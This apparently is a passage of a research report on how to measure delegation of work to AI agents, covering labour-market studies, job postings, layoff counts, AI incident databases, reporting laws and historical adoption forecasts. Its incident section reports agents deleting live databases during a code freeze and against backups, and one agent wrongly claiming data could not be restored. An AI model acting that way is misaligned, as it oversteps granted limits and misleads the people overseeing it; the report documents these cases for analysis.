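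The Danish result is precise, but it covers a period before most firms had usable agents. It conflicts less with the Stanford study than it seems. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If their employment fell by 19% and everyone else's stayed the same, total employment would fall by less than 2%, which the Danish study might not detect if Danish workplaces have a similar mix of ages. In comments published with the research summary, Humlum himself warns that headline employment and wage figures will miss changes already under way.

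Anthropic's March 2026 study tried to improve on earlier measures of exposure, most of which estimate what a language model could do in theory. Its "observed exposure" measure counts a task only if a language model could do it in theory and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. The measure gives full weight to automation and half weight to augmentation, where people work with Claude, and averages across tasks by the time an occupation spends on each. If workers in an occupation spend half their time on tasks that Claude automates and 30% on tasks that it augments, the occupation's observed exposure is 65%. For computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%.

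Anthropic used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% who had no observed exposure. The difference had hardly changed since ChatGPT's launch. But the method could miss an increase smaller than about one percentage point, which for a quarter of the American workforce is roughly 400,000 people.

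Anthropic did find a change in hiring among 22-to-25-year-olds. Each month about 2% of them started a job in an unexposed occupation, and this rate stayed stable. From 2024 they became less likely to start one in the most exposed occupations, where the average rate since ChatGPT's launch was 14% below that of 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and the people not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to school. It is still useful support for the Stanford result because it comes from a household survey instead of one company's clients.

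One weakness of measuring exposure by usage is that low hiring may cause high exposure rather than result from it, because companies that can't find or afford junior staff may turn to Claude.

### Why software postings fell

Postings give a similar but noisier picture. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies that found fewer postings for roles that AI can substitute for, with especially large declines at entry level, and more postings where AI mainly assists people. It also notes that occupations exposed to AI tend to be sensitive to the wider economy, which is the central problem with all of these studies. Software is the clearest case. On Indeed's index, American software postings peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level and had already fallen well below that when ChatGPT came out. Even the models of 2023 had time horizons of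 a few minutes, so agents can't have started the decline.

The timing fits interest rates better. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and software companies often depend on investors who are willing to wait years for a profit. Controlling for interest rates made little difference to the Stanford study's results, but its measure of their effects is based on rate changes before 2020, which most affected goods industries such as construction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. However, the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

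Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The gap for young workers hardly changed when the Stanford team left out technology firms, or all computer occupations, so a technology slump doesn't fully explain it. The slump in software could still have a different cause from the rest of the gap, and this result doesn't show that AI caused it.

A change in American tax law is a less familiar possible cause of the fall in software postings. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it at once. Under the five-year schedule for domestic work, a start-up that spent its entire $1 million of revenue on programmers in the United States could deduct only 10% of that cost in the first year. It therefore owed 21% tax on $900,000, or $189,000, despite making no profit. Congress restored the immediate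 deduction for domestic work in July 2025. The 11% rise in software postings reported in early 2026 is consistent with the tax rule having been a major cause, but it is weak evidence because interest rates had also fallen and firms wanted more AI products.

The rise of remote work could have reduced junior hiring by making it easier to send jobs abroad or harder to train new staff. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and entry-level hiring. The Stanford team followed their method as closely as possible and still found the link. The results most likely differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, while the Stanford team used payrolls. In the payroll data, young workers also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank telling, so outsourcing can't be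 the whole explanation.

Judging by timing alone, interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom most plausibly caused the initial fall in software postings, with the tax rule adding to it. AI more plausibly explains why junior hiring stayed weak afterwards.

### Hiring less without firing anyone

Anthropic's interviews at the 58 companies help explain how AI could affect hiring without raising unemployment. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account in Chinese, reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two had dismissed people after automation eliminated their positions. Five others had dismissed people who refused to use AI.

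Neely reports that about a third of the reductions came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned, and most of the rest from growing without adding staff. If 12% of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year and it replaces half of them, its workforce shrinks by 6% a year without layoffs. Growth without hiring is harder to measure. If a company would once have grown from 1,000 people to 1,100 but now stays at 1,000, its reduction consists of 100 jobs that were never created. Employment statistics show no fall, and postings show one only in comparison with what the company would otherwise have advertised.

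People who would have been hired into exposed occupations can be missing from the unemployment figures for those occupations. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. Others stay at university or take a job in a café, so they usually aren't counted as unemployed. Unemployment in exposed occupations therefore mostly measures layoffs, which many employers try to avoid.

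Contractors are easier to cut than employees, and nine of the companies had reduced outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work. Huxiu mentions a financial company that dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. American job postings wouldn't show these cuts. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers see them as a possible early warning for countries that sell business services abroad.

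The respondents are customers of Anthropic, which asked the questions. Anthropic chose the sample for variety, so "two thirds" isn't an estimate for American businesses as a whole. The answers also depend on managers knowing how many people they would have hired without AI, which nobody can check. Six start-ups estimated that they would need four times as many staff on average without AI, but they might not exist if they had to pay that many people.

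In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, concluded that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen more among workers in jobs exposed to AI than among others. McCrory also said that hiring of young people in those jobs had softened over the past year. His conclusion is compatible with the interviews, because most of the 58 companies described changes that wouldn't raise unemployment soon, and might never do so if young people find other work.

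### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the reasons employers give for announced job cuts. According to figures reposted on longform.social (2026), employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, or 5% of the total, and for about 10% of cuts in February 2026. One month's figure can depend on a few large companies, so the February share does not yet establish a trend.

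The count records what employers say about planned cuts, and employers have reasons to mention AI. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is adopting new technology than that sales are weak or it hired too many people in 2021. When the payments company Block cut its staff by half, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, described a shift to an "intelligence-native" model. Such an announcement can't show how much work AI agents had already taken over from the departing employees.

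Some employers cut jobs early because they sincerely expect AI to take over the work. AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026) summarises a Harvard Business Review investigation that found companies basing layoffs on what they expected AI to do, not on what it was already doing. If those expectations are wrong, the firms will have to hire again, and an analyst who used the layoffs to measure delegation will have counted work that agents never did.

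The count can also be too low. As Neely points out, companies can freeze hiring without announcing it, and most of the companies Anthropic interviewed would add nothing to Challenger's total. Layoff announcements are a poor measure because they can err in either direction, and they are most useful as a record of what employers want the public to believe about AI.

### When postings lead and when they lag

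Job postings lead employment because employers normally advertise a job before filling it. They are also available sooner than most employment data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which tracks the ADP figures every month, came out in August, while job sites can count advertisements daily. Postings predict employment less reliably if the share of advertisements that employers don't intend to fill is changing, so a forecaster would want to compare postings with later hires in the same occupation.

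Postings for work that agents can do usually fall some time after firms delegate it, because a firm normally doesn't decide it needs fewer people until agents are doing the work. If the firm sets its hiring plan once a year, this can delay the fall by up to another twelve months. A firm with plenty of unmet demand may never reduce its hiring, however much it delegates. Steady postings are therefore not evidence that agents are doing little work.

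Job postings can also fall before much work has been delegated to AI, if managers cut hiring in anticipation. One of the 58 companies introduced an AI tool for approving documents, planned to double each reviewer's output and cut the number of reviewers it intended to hire by more than 90%. Huxiu reports that the managers then struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice the work, and that some reviewers finished a review in two minutes while others still needed more than ten.

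To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs dated records of both job postings and the agent's unassisted work at the same firm. If an insurer's agent was closing claims without help by January and the insurer stopped advertising for claims handlers in June, postings lagged by five months. If the advertisements stopped first, the insurer was acting on a forecast, and the analyst could check its later records to see whether the agent ever took over the claims.

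## Incident reports

An accident can reveal what an agent had permission to do, which surveys and job postings don't record. For example, an agent can't delete a company's records unless somebody has given it access to them. A well-documented accident is therefore good evidence of what a particular person or firm has delegated, but the number of accidents is much weaker evidence of how much people delegate overall, because it also depends on how often agents fail and who reports the failures.

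### What the Replit deletion established

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds applications from a user's description. Fortune (2025) reports that during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system should have changed, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent's replies also wrongly stated that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it.

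Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted a live application's data while doing development work. The agent could therefore change live data, and the freeze was only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit had originally used a single database for both development and live use, according to a summary of Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*. Lemkin may never have decided to give an agent power over live records, so if a survey had asked him the day before the deletion whether he had done so, he might honestly have said no.

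The case doesn't show how common such access was. Lemkin was running an experiment, and nobody published how many other Replit users had live data that an agent could access, or how many of them lost some. One deletion is compatible with a failure rate of one project in a hundred or one in a million. The case is also poor evidence of why the agent failed. The agent attributed the deletion to panic, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without reliable knowledge of the cause, and this one had just been wrong about recovering the data.

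A similar accident in April 2026 is better evidence of ordinary business use. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted the company's customers. A working business had evidently left both its live data and its backups open to an agent, but we can't tell from two accidents nine months apart whether more firms were doing this.

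### How the AI Incident Database counts

In 2018, Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database, inspired by how aviation collects and studies its accidents. Its editors work from public sources such as news articles and court filings. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

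A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If an agent tries to delete a database and its own approval prompt stops it, the event normally doesn't qualify. The incident database therefore omits many cases in which a human in the loop stopped an agent as designed, although those cases would also show what people let agents attempt.

The database counts several articles about one event as a single incident. For example, its record of the Replit deletion, *Incident 1152*, combines five reports. A later lawsuit or official investigation goes into the existing record, and the editors can group a separate event with an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are similar.

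The database had over 750 incidents in 2024, when its editors published *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1,618. The ranges of incident numbers in the quarterly roundups give the recent pace:

| Period | New incidents |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
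| May–July 2026 | 148 |

Part of the 36% jump in reported incidents in the last quarter came from one editor looking more closely at Kosovo. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then working backwards through local coverage. About 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which is over a third of the increase. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

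Only 11 of the 148 are in the roundup's group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Some of those involve criminals or security tests, so fewer than 11 are accidents during ordinary delegated work.

The database has a tag for "AI agent systems". Under the guide, editors should use it only when there is evidence of consequential, multi-step action through tools, permissions or delegated authority, and should not rely on a supplier's use of the word "agent". This definition is stricter than those in most business surveys. But the October 2026 version of the guide expanded the vocabulary for agents and doesn't require editors to add missing system tags to old records. The number of tagged incidents could therefore rise because editors use the tag more often.

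### How the OECD's monitor counts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated alternative. Its data supplier processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models then sort the AI-related events. An event is an "incident" if it has caused harm and a "hazard" if it could plausibly lead to harm.

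Around 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, nearly 12 times as many as the AI Incident Database had at the end of July. Much of the gap comes from what each counts. The monitor's entries for that week include job cuts at the airline Qantas, a forecast of job losses in Germany, and Microsoft's lobbying over data-centre parts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025.

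The total had been about 18,579 around 22 October, so the monitor was adding nearly 19 entries a day, up from about 11 a day in 2025, based on the monthly average of 330 in Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Some of the increase could be duplicates. The software merges entries by finding the ten most similar existing summaries and having a language model decide whether any describes the same event. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Duplicates can also appear sooner. In October, the monitor had three entries within two days about AI discovering the same flaws in the programming language PHP, two classed as incidents and one as a hazard.

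The monitor also has a field for "autonomy level", but filtering by it doesn't identify agents reliably. A language model fills it in from news articles, and many entries lack it. An entry about the recommendation feeds on Facebook and Instagram has the label "high-action autonomy", with no human in the loop, while an entry about Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task has the label "low-action autonomy".

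Early mistakes can also remain in the record, because the software writes each summary when it adds the event. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still attributes "permanent data loss" to the accident, although Lemkin recovered the data.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could correct for the news media's choices about which incidents to cover, but the two main laws cover few of the accidents that would help measure delegation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers death or injury caused by losing control of a model, or by someone tampering with or stealing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It also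 covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of one event killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls also counts if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. It defines "serious incidents" as deaths, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

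| Duty | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | No public register of incidents |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No public register of incidents |

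The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027.

Neither law would have produced a public record of the Replit deletion. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below California's thresholds, and building applications isn't one of the EU's listed high-risk uses. The PocketOS incident probably wouldn't have produced one either, despite its 30-hour outage. These laws are meant to warn authorities about severe harm, so an absence of reports under them is weak evidence of how much work agents do.

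*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) adds that governments don't yet have the infrastructure to collect and distribute incident data on a large scale. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and create a route for federal reporting. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, Australia announced a regulator that would require rapid reports. Such rules would increase the number of recorded incidents as soon as they took effect, even if agents were no more dangerous than before.

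### Why a count needs a denominator

The number of incidents that become public, $N$, depends on three things:

$$N = U \times h \times d$$

Here $U$ is the amount of agent use, $h$ is the number of accidents per unit of use and $d$ is the share of accidents that someone reports publicly. If public incidents double while agent use grows tenfold, reported incidents per unit of use fall to a fifth of their earlier level ($2/10$). If $d$ has not changed, $h$ has also fallen to a fifth. But if $d$ has dropped from 10% to 2%, $h$ is unchanged, and reported incidents per unit of use fell only because people reported a smaller share of accidents.

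The same problem makes it hard to infer delegation from accidents. A doubling of $N$ could mean that people use agents twice as much, that agents fail twice as often, or that newspapers report a larger share of the failures. Estimating $U$ requires knowing $h$ and $d$, and no public source measures either for agents in general.

Much of the missing information stays inside AI companies, so *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that outsiders need structured access to the logs of deployed systems to study real harms. The OECD divides its incident count by the number of news events about AI, and on that basis incidents have become less common. But this measures incidents relative to AI news rather than AI use, so a week of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the figure even if the number of accidents stayed the same.

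Total agent hours wouldn't always be the right denominator either. An agent that can only read documents can't delete a database, however long it runs. Suppose total agent hours grow tenfold, but the hours in which agents can change live data only double because most of the new use is drafting and research. If database deletions also double, the rate per agent hour falls to a fifth, while the risk to a firm that gives an agent access to live data hasn't changed. Estimates like Anthropic's, which found that 0.8% of API tool calls were apparently irreversible, are a start toward measuring this narrower denominator.

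Rare accidents need a very large denominator. If accidents occur independently with probability $r$ per session, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

If each session independently has a small probability $r$ of an accident, the chance of seeing none in $n$ sessions drops to 5% when $rn$ is about 3. A firm that has run 1,000 sessions without an accident can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For a firm that runs an agent 1,000 times a day, that still allows an average of up to about three accidents a day.

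### Automated vehicles, where someone counts the miles

Transport has better denominators for calculating incident rates, such as passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database's page on its criteria, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A raw count of deaths would understate this improvement because people now fly much more.

For automated vehicles, crash reports and mileage are both available, at least for some companies. The American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021. It doesn't adjust the totals for distance, but the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2024), who worked for Waymo, compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

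| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |

The injury rate of 0.6 per million miles was based on only about four crashes, so one more would have raised it by a quarter. Later work by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and again found fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

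A robotaxi's sensors can also detect minor scrapes that human drivers might never report to the police, so comparing every Waymo contact with police-reported human crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. Comparing only crashes with injuries is fairer, but people fail to report some of those too, so Waymo's researchers have to adjust the human figures.

Without mileage, even a simple ranking of companies by incident count can mislead. The AI Incident Database's batch for May to July 2026 includes seven incidents naming Waymo and three naming its competitor Zoox. Waymo runs a much larger service, so the higher count doesn't show that Waymo is more dangerous. The ratio of incidents also doesn't show how much larger Waymo's service is, yet using incidents to measure delegation requires that kind of inference.

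AI agents have no obvious unit of exposure comparable to miles driven for cars. An hour spent answering customers' questions carries different risks from an hour spent moving money, and the number of hours depends on how a company counts waiting time and sub-agents. A workable incident rate would probably cover one kind of action, such as accidental deletions per million sessions in which an agent has permission to delete live data.

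### More searching finds more incidents

Software security shows how quickly a count can rise when searching becomes easier. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. A vulnerability can sit undiscovered in a program for years, so the increase doesn't mean that programmers wrote twice as many faults in 2026.

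The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that most of the increase isn't alarming. But the number of known exploited vulnerabilities probably rose too, since 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400, compared with 700 for 50,000. Better detection of attacks could explain some of that rise. If AI had found only obscure flaws that attackers ignored, the exploited share would have fallen by about half.

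A company's count of agent incidents could rise because its supervision has improved. If it starts using AI to search its agents' logs for unauthorised actions, it may find hundreds that employees had missed. A competitor that doesn't search will appear safer. Severe outcomes, such as outages lasting more than a day, are better for comparisons over time because people notice them without searching.

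### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to publicise

McGregor thinks liability is the main reason companies share so little. A detailed account of how a product caused harm would help engineers prevent a repeat, but someone suing the company could obtain it and use it in court. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing an event as a harm. In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE opened a confidential site where companies can report attacks on their AI systems. Confidentiality should encourage reporting, but those reports don't improve the public count.

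Customers have reasons to keep quiet too. A firm whose agent deletes its records by mistake may not want clients to know, and an employee who restores the files from a backup may not tell a manager. Public databases therefore probably miss most minor accidents, and an even larger share of those in confidential work such as banking and law.

Other people gain from publicity. A company selling tools to supervise agents can use an accident in its advertising, and a developer may publish a failure from its own tests to show that it takes safety seriously. Lemkin had an audience of software founders and posted about the deletion as it unfolded, which helps explain why Replit's chief executive replied in public. The AI Incident Database has five reports on that case but only one on a similar accident the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted a user's files. The case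 of the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted reached the OECD's monitor even though he recovered them. The same mistake on an office clerk's computer probably wouldn't have made the news.

Media attention also changes over time. The first few database deletions got coverage partly because they were novel. If agents become commonplace, reporters may ignore accidents that would have made headlines in 2025, and $d$ will fall while $U$ rises. A single major accident could raise $d$ for a few months, as journalists look for similar cases.

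### Do incidents lead, coincide with or lag delegation?

Incident totals are lagging and unreliable indicators of how much work people delegate to agents, because an accident can happen only after someone has given an agent the relevant access. The accident may follow a few minutes or many months later, and publication and editing add more delay. Of the 11 incidents in the agent and cybersecurity group that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, four had happened before May, one of them in December 2025.

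A single incident can still be the earliest public evidence that people are delegating a new kind of task to agents. Usage statistics drop rare categories, surveys take time to add questions, and job postings may never change. In October 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and other large American banks were restricting unauthorised AI agents that had accessed customers' accounts. These reports are an early sign that agents had reached personal banking, but they don't show how many customers had given the agents access.

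Incidents can also precede changes in autonomy. After the 2025 deletion, Replit separated development databases from live ones and added a planning-only mode. Both changes limit what its agents can do without a person. The banks' restrictions will have a similar effect if they last. A serious accident could therefore come before a fall in autonomy, even while the number of delegated tasks keeps growing.

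Incident reports would be more useful for tracking delegation if they recorded what the agent had permission to do, whether a person had approved the action, and how many sessions the firm had run with those permissions. Firms usually have the first two already, and the third would let readers calculate the rate of incidents per session.

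## What adoption figures foretold for earlier technologies

Most indicators of delegation to AI agents have existed for only two or three years, too short a time to test whether they predict anything. Records for older technologies run for decades. Forecasters of internet traffic, solar power and self-driving cars also had to rely on proxies, and their forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

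### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Hybrid seed corn, a cross between different strains, yields about 15 to 20% more than the seed American farmers planted before the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land under hybrids in each state and crop district:

$$a(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(b + rt)}}$$

The share $a$ rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches the ceiling $K$. The slope $r$ sets how fast it rises, and $b$ sets when the rise begins. With a slope of 1, the share goes from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years.

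Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributes most of the regional differences in adoption to profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the largest markets, and farmers switched faster where the land was productive, because a 15% gain is worth more on a field that already yields a lot. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. A curve fitted to Iowa couldn't have predicted when Alabama would start. A curve fitted to programmers' use of agents may be equally poor at predicting adoption by insurers, who need agents that work with their own records and rules.

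Almost no farmer planted hybrid corn on all his corn land the first time. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore much higher than the share of corn land planted with them. Similarly, the share of firms using AI can be much higher than the share of work they hand over to it.

The ceilings differed too. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and unreliable. Griliches adds that a ceiling can move if better hybrids appear or the market for corn improves.

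### The Bass model

Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) gives a reason for the S-shape, which is that people copy each other. In yearly steps, the number of new adopters is

$$n(t) = \left[\,p + \frac{q}{M}\,N(t-1)\right]\big[M - N(t-1)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number who have adopted so far and $M$ is the number who ever will. The second bracket counts those who haven't adopted yet, and the first gives the chance that each of them does so this year. Part of that chance, $p$, doesn't depend on anyone else. The rest grows with the share of people who already have the product, at a rate set by $q$. Marketing researchers call $p$ the coefficient of innovation and $q$ the coefficient of imitation, and typical values are about 0.03 and 0.38.

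With those values and 1,000 eventual adopters, 30 firms adopt in the first year, 40 in the second and 53 in the third. New adoptions peak at about 110 in the eighth year and then decline because fewer firms are left to adopt.

When Bass applied his model to historical data on eleven consumer products, it predicted the size and timing of peak sales well. But Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model* that a company can estimate the parameters well only after several years of sales, when it has already made its main investment decisions. Most of the past cases are products that succeeded, so a forecast based on them will tend to be too optimistic about a new one. The basic model also counts only first purchases, so it can't show how much work a firm later delegates to agents.

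### Why early data can't fix the ceiling

If 1% of firms delegate a certain kind of work to agents this year and 2% do so next year, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10% fits both figures exactly, and so does one with a ceiling of 100%.

| | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Year 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Year 2 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Year 5 | 8.6% | 25.4% |
| Year 10 | 10.0% | 92.0% |

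By year two the curves differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and a small error in the first survey can hide that difference. If the true figure in year 0 was 1.1%, the curve with a 100% ceiling also gives 3.6% in year two. Rewording one question in the US Census survey changed the reported adoption rate by about seven percentage points, many times the difference a forecaster would need to detect.

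More adoption data improve forecasts less than one might expect. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. Each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated final market by about 5%. The estimate was often close to the latest data point and rose with it. The same happened with simulated data that followed the Bass model exactly, so a wrong model wasn't the only cause. In realistic conditions, the standard method can put the final market 20% too low and the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. Someone using it would expect adoption to rise fast and then stop too soon. Making the model more flexible made the estimates shift even more.

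Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating the market size from another source, such as a survey of what people intend to buy, and using the sales data only to estimate $p$ and $q$. For agents, the equivalent would be estimating how much work they could do well enough and how much of it employers would let them do. Both change whenever a better model comes out, much as better hybrids raised the ceiling for corn.

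### Internet traffic

In 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported in *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. The claim is associated with UUNet, a large network operator owned by WorldCom. Odlyzko, then at AT&T, estimated in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had only about doubled each year since early 1997. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied traffic by about 25,000 from the end of 1996 to the end of 2000, but by Odlyzko's estimates it grew between 13-fold and 23-fold.

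The claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic grew about 100-fold over the two years, but people kept quoting the rate after it had fallen.

Odlyzko showed, without needing secret data, that such growth couldn't have lasted. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, then by the end of 2000 each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

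Odlyzko asked network engineers why nobody had corrected the story, and posted their answers in a *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010). Newcomers at small companies tended to believe it because their own traffic was growing so fast. One remembered 1,000-fold growth in two years. Engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the story was false but kept quiet, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because it helped them win budgets. AT&T's internet business was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Its own traffic was growing fourfold, so it believed it was losing market share when it was quickly gaining it.

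An estimated growth rate can be badly wrong even when the technology succeeds. People who expected the internet to become important were right, and its traffic doubled each year, far faster than telephone traffic grew. But companies that built networks for a 12-fold rise each year ended up with unused fibre, and many went bankrupt.

### Solar power

Official forecasts of solar power erred in the opposite direction. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every edition from 1993 to 2022. They reported in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but those for solar were repeatedly too low.

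*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the projections came out too low. Each new edition started from the latest figure for annual installations and then held installations roughly flat. If installations grow by 25% a year, a flat projection is too low by a factor of three after five years. Updating the starting point each year doesn't fix this if the growth assumption stays the same.

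Even the IEA's ambitious 2022 scenario, which worked backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050, had annual solar additions peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) implies that the world added more than 600 gigawatts in 2025. Yet according to pv magazine, the agency's 2025 *Outlook* projected that additions would average 540 gigawatts a year through 2035, largely because grids are struggling to absorb more.

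The IEA's scenarios show what would follow from particular policies and aren't predictions, but users treated them as forecasts. Those users could have corrected for the error, because it ran in the same direction for two decades. A flat projection will be right once growth slows, as it eventually must.

### Cost trends with honest error bars

Extrapolation has worked better for costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. For each technology, they started from past dates, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years, and used it to predict costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

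Their model treats the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with a trend:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n$ is that year's shock. A shock shifts all later costs, so errors build up. With $m$ years of past changes and a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

$$\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With six years of data, and therefore five yearly changes, the typical error of a five-year forecast is 2.9 times that of a one-year forecast, measured in logarithms. If the one-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the five-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about three.

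The real errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, once Farmer and Lafond accounted for the tendency of unusually good or bad years to cluster. Without that adjustment, the formula underestimated the squared errors by about half.

The resulting error bars are wide. Solar modules cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. The method's central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, but the 95% range runs from 2 cents to $1.18, and there is a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. We can therefore be fairly confident that the price would fall, but not about how far.

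The test also makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose these using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Even among the technologies they kept, progress was somewhat slower than predicted at the longest horizons.

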